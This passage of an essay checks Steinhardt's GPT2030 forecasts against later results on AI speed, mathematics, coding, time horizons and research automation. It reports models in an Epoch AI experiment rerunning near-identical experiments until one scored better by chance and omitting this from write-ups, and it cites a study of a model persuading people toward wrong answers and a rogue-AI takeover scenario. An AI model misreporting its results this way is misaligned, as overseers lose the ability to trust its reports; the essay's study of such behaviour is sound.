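The 1.8 million human-years of work would take as much computation as the training run used. If the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it, the work takes as long as training did. Making each copy faster doesn't help, because the same chips can then run fewer copies. Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies at human speed, a figure that allowed for a training run of up to 1.2 years, become 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed, and those would need 1.2 years to finish. To finish in 2.4 months, the developer would need either to have trained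 the model in 2.4 months or to have six times as many chips, which is within the tenfold expansion Steinhardt thought possible. He presented the 2.4 months as a result of the model's speed, but it depends on how many chips the developer has. With only the training chips and a 1.2-year run, the 14,400 agents at 125 times human speed become 2,400, even under his own exchange rate.

Rose Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (2024), the best-known attempt to make his numbers vivid, relies on the same assumption. Hadshar estimated how many people it would take to do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Because copies work nonstop and a person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, the answer is around 40 million people. That is more than the world's 30 million or so software engineers and close to Germany's labour force of 44 million. If the developer has only the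 chips from a 1.2-year training run, the same conversion gives about 6.6 million people.

### Learning by many copies at once

Copies of a model start with identical weights, so they can share what they learn in a way that people can't. Each copy uses its own experience to calculate how its weights should change. A central server averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. Steinhardt credited the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Training already works much like this, with batches of millions of tokens. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) found that increasing the batch size loses little efficiency until the batch reaches a critical size.

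Steinhardt estimated in two ways that there would be at least a million copies. One estimate was based on the developer's chips, which could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. The other was based on the number of users. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he assumed that each requested a few minutes' worth of text, or about 50,000 days' worth in total per day. With 20 times as many users, or roughly 250 million, the daily total would be a million days' worth. That is about 2,700 years, which he rounded down to 2,500 years of learning per day.

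Hadshar suggested that Steinhardt had left out the fivefold speedup to be conservative, and that including it would give 13,500 years. In the estimate based on chips, including it would count the speed twice, because the 1.5 million copies already use all of the chips' capacity. At 5 times human speed, the chips could run only 300,000 copies.

Hadshar estimated that 2,500 years of learning a day is about a third of the studying done by all the world's PhD students and more than ten times the work of all AI researchers. Tom Davidson replied that the model would probably learn much less from each example than a person does. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, around a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and people learn languages and mathematics from far fewer examples. He thought the comparisons were more useful for estimating how much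 knowledge a model could produce for others, such as scientific papers, than for estimating how fast the model itself would improve.

Davidson also pointed out that some learning has to happen in sequence, so extra copies eventually stop helping, and that some depends on real-world experiments, which may not get faster. Hadshar accepted these points but asked for examples of fields where sequential thinking would be the limit, since she had little sense of how much it would matter. Where it does matter, a developer would want fewer, faster copies, which the measurements above suggest are expensive.

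A reader of Steinhardt's post on LessWrong made a different objection. Someone who spends years learning a subject looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows up long lines of thought and connects what they find, but a model answering users doesn't. Users also tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. This is a strong objection to relying on users' conversations for learning, because 2,500 years of them could repeat the same few lessons many times. It applies less to reinforcement learning, where the developer can choose problems the model finds hard.

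The 250 million daily users that Steinhardt had in mind arrived early. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and fewer than a third of them would need to use it on a given day to reach his figure.

Companies use some of those conversations to train later models, but the leading chatbots don't generally learn continuously by updating their weights as they talk to people. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but Artificial Analysis lists its knowledge as ending in April 2026. Some narrower systems do work much as Steinhardt described. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains one built by Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor's model for suggesting the next edit handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company kept retraining it on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. One resulting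 version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### Practice at persuasion

Manipulation was the skill Steinhardt most worried a model would learn this way. Con artists get good by practising on hundreds of people. A model talking to a million users at once would gain 114 years of experience in an hour if someone trained it on the results.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested a model against people in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants took an online quiz while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn extra money for succeeding, but the model persuaded participants more often, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. Paid volunteers are easier to beat than professional con artists,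 and little is at stake in changing a quiz answer. Still, the model beat them without the mass practice on users that Steinhardt thought would produce this skill.

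## Predicting skills, autonomy and effects on society

A model's speed and number of copies matter only for work it can do. Steinhardt had no formula for skills like the one for training overhang, so for each skill he looked at how fast scores had been rising, which known improvements developers had yet to use fully, and when Metaculus forecasters expected AI to pass a milestone. He then compared the milestone with what human experts can do.

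The best score on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems had risen by more than 30 points in a year. Steinhardt thought easy gains were still available from fewer arithmetic mistakes, better step-by-step reasoning, better data and autoformalisation (translating ordinary mathematics into a language a computer can check). Metaculus forecasters predicted a score of 92% by 2025, and their median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. Steinhardt concluded that GPT2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems.

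His case for coding was similar. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on interview-style problems published after its training cutoff. On APPS, a much harder set of programming problems, a system called Parsel had raised the best score from 7.8% to 25.5%. The median Metaculus forecast was that a system would reach 80% in 2027, a score Steinhardt thought only the very best programmers could match. He expected hacking to improve along with coding, partly because a model can search large codebases more persistently than a person.

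The weakest step in the argument is inferring professional skill from benchmark performance. Benchmark problems are short and have known answers, while much of a mathematician's or programmer's work involves long problems whose answers aren't known in advance.

### The theorem test

Steinhardt proposed one precise test of his claim about mathematics, in which the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would try to prove five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would prove a larger share of them than the median faculty member and would also be faster than the median on those it proved. Because the forecast requires both, it implies at least a 50% chance of each.

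The difficulty depends on details he left open, especially the time limit. Most mathematicians don't work in combinatorics, so the median professor might prove none of the five, and the model would then need only one quick proof to win. A fair test would also need theorems too new to be in the model's training data.

The mathematical milestones came early. OpenAI reported 94.8% on MATH for its o1 model in September 2024. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the Olympiad problems in July 2025, three years ahead of the Metaculus median. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. One proof doesn't establish how often a model would succeed on randomly chosen theorems. But the test only requires beating the median professor, usually outside that professor's specialty, and the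 best current models seem very likely to do that.

Coding is harder to judge, because developers have largely moved from APPS to tests closer to real work. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change the AI wrote. A model can beat nearly everyone at programming contests, but the best score in the comparison Anthropic reported in November was Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%, which means maintainers would reject about half of its changes.

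### Which work would change most

Steinhardt didn't expect skill alone to transform a line of work. GPT2030 would be uneven, experiments would still take time and money, and the model would still need supervision. He therefore expected it to have the most effect on tasks that:

- rely on skills in which the model is strong compared with people;
- need only data that the model can collect quickly and cheaply;
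- divide in advance into parts the model can do reliably, or come with clear automatic feedback.

Mathematics meets all of these conditions, since it needs only thinking and writing, and a proof is either right or wrong. Steinhardt thought GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research and produce at least ten times mathematicians' annual output every few days. He based that comparison on a mistaken figure of 360,000 fast agents, but it still holds with the corrected figure of 14,400. Given enough chips, that many agents would do about 63,000 working years in three days, or 21 times the annual work of the 3,000 mathematicians he counted in the United States. "Almost all" still goes further than his conditions support, because a computer can check whether a proof is right but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

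He expected less of GPT2030 in machine-learning research. It would run experiments, make plots and write up results on its own, while people chose the direction and evaluated the findings. A graduate student might then have the resources of a professor with several strong students.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to testing this division of labour. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use and computing credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

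The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. After receiving automated reviews that listed flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with a different model and different software had nearly all the same problems.

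A clear numerical goal didn't solve the problem either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for extra training time, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out.

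Steinhardt had warned that write-ups might be unreliable, and in this experiment people had to check every result. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short of its results, which suggests that carrying out a known idea is still difficult too. Scoring was automatic, but each attempt took a lot of computing time, and random variation could look like progress. Getting clear results with little computing time may therefore matter as much as having a goal that can be checked.

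### How long a model can work alone

Steinhardt expected autonomy to be the main bottleneck, and his forecast for it was his roughest. Models in 2023 could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and the quality fell. He guessed that GPT2030 would do the equivalent of several days of human work before someone had to reset or steer it. If it worked at 5 times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours.

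Steinhardt had no trend to extrapolate. At 500 tokens a minute, 3,000 tokens is six minutes of human thought. Reaching three eight-hour days by 2030 would require a 240-fold increase, or a doubling every 10 or 11 months.

METR's time horizons, first published in 2025, provide the nearest thing to a trend. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, which has roughly the form

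chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The figures through early 2026 come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last figure is METR's result from November, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

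| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 600-fold since GPT-4, doubling about every four and a half months. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. Even people who extrapolated the trend underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative.

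Steinhardt and METR were measuring different things, so a working week on METR's measure doesn't mean that models reached his "several days" more than three years early. His figure is how long a model can keep working before a person has to intervene. METR's is the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. They also fail about half of the tasks at the 50% horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and its human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it.

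The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied are a closer comparison for Steinhardt's guess. They ran for days but abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, so a supervisor would have needed to step in on the first day.

The horizons are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few very long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newer results from a set with longer tasks. In a separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean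 equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do worse on work that can't be scored automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

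*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data, so an extrapolated horizon of a working week would correspond to about an hour. Steinhardt's guess was far too low for well-specified software tasks, but models may still be well short of it on open-ended research.

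### Xuan's objection to superhuman skill

The AI researcher Xuan accepted that models would become faster and run as many copies, but doubted they would become superhuman. Xuan cited studies in which transformers, the type of network used in GPT models, solved multi-step problems by matching patterns from their training examples, then failed on cases that required the general method. A large enough collection of shortcuts can fit any finite dataset as well as the general method does, so training with more data or computing power would not favor the general method.

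Others replied that these studies left out the tools and additional software people use with transformers, and that researchers had seven years to find a better design. Xuan answered that Steinhardt should then state that his forecast depended on new algorithms as well as on scale.

Results in mathematics have since gone against Xuan's conclusion. They are weaker evidence against the argument about shortcuts, because a model that relies on shortcuts can still find correct proofs if a checker rejects the bad ones. Xuan also had a point about algorithms, since much of the progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning, which Steinhardt's projections didn't include.

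### Kokotajlo on autonomy, acceleration and misalignment

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, thought Steinhardt's guess about autonomy would soon be out of date. He expected that once a model could reliably do many kinds of task that take a human a day, what it had learned would quickly carry over to tasks that take weeks, months and years.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a model, like an employee, needs check-ins because it gradually loses track of what the manager wants. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar when their agents drifted from explicit instructions about time and paper length. The measured horizon has grown quickly since passing a working day, but it hasn't jumped to months. That doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate on software tasks, well short of the broad reliability he had in mind.

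His argument that AI research would speed itself up, and so bring GPT2030's abilities forward, has more support. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this already meets Anthropic's own definition of dramatic acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

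How could research go twice as fast when agents still do it badly? Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point to Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If half of the work became 100 times faster, the whole would go just under twice as fast. The pace of research could therefore almost double while people still chose the questions and judged the results, much as Steinhardt expected. For research to go much faster, AI would have to take over some of that remaining work. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how hard it will be to overcome such bottlenecks, though they don't expect gains on automatically checkable tasks alone to lead to explosive progress. Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

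Kokotajlo also noticed that the forecast barely mentioned misalignment, the possibility that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He expected GPT2030 to understand its own situation and act strategically, and asked why it wouldn't then be a powerful adversary. Steinhardt addressed misalignment in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023), which describes four scenarios. In one, competition between AI systems ends with a rogue AI taking over.

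### Attack and defence in computer security

Steinhardt worried about hacking because it fits his conditions well. A model can search for one kind of flaw at a time, and it's easy to tell whether an attack worked. Several commenters thought defenders would benefit more, since they can run the same model on their own software before releasing it. Each fix leaves attackers fewer flaws to find, and in principle defenders can prove that some programs have none.

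Others replied that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. A survey of 127 home routers found security problems in every one, and 46 had received no update in the previous year. Attackers can exploit a new flaw at once, but owners may take years to replace old software, which may no longer have a maintainer. One commenter expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later, once automated checks became a normal part of writing software. Giving defenders early access to new models could shorten the dangerous period.

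Cybench scores at the end of 2025 showed that models had improved at hacking exercises faster than forecasters expected. The scores don't show whether attackers or defenders gain, because that also depends on how quickly people fix the vulnerabilities that models find.

### New kinds of data and robots

Steinhardt expected developers to train models on proteins, medical data and engineering designs because the results would be valuable and text was running out. He thought this training might give GPT2030 an intuitive grasp of subjects in which people have little experience. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. The models used reasoning and code, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The result supports his forecast about protein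 engineering more than his idea that new data would produce new intuitions.

He was less confident about robots. Physical training data costs much more to collect than text, and evolution has made people good at handling objects, so models have a higher standard to meet. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own.
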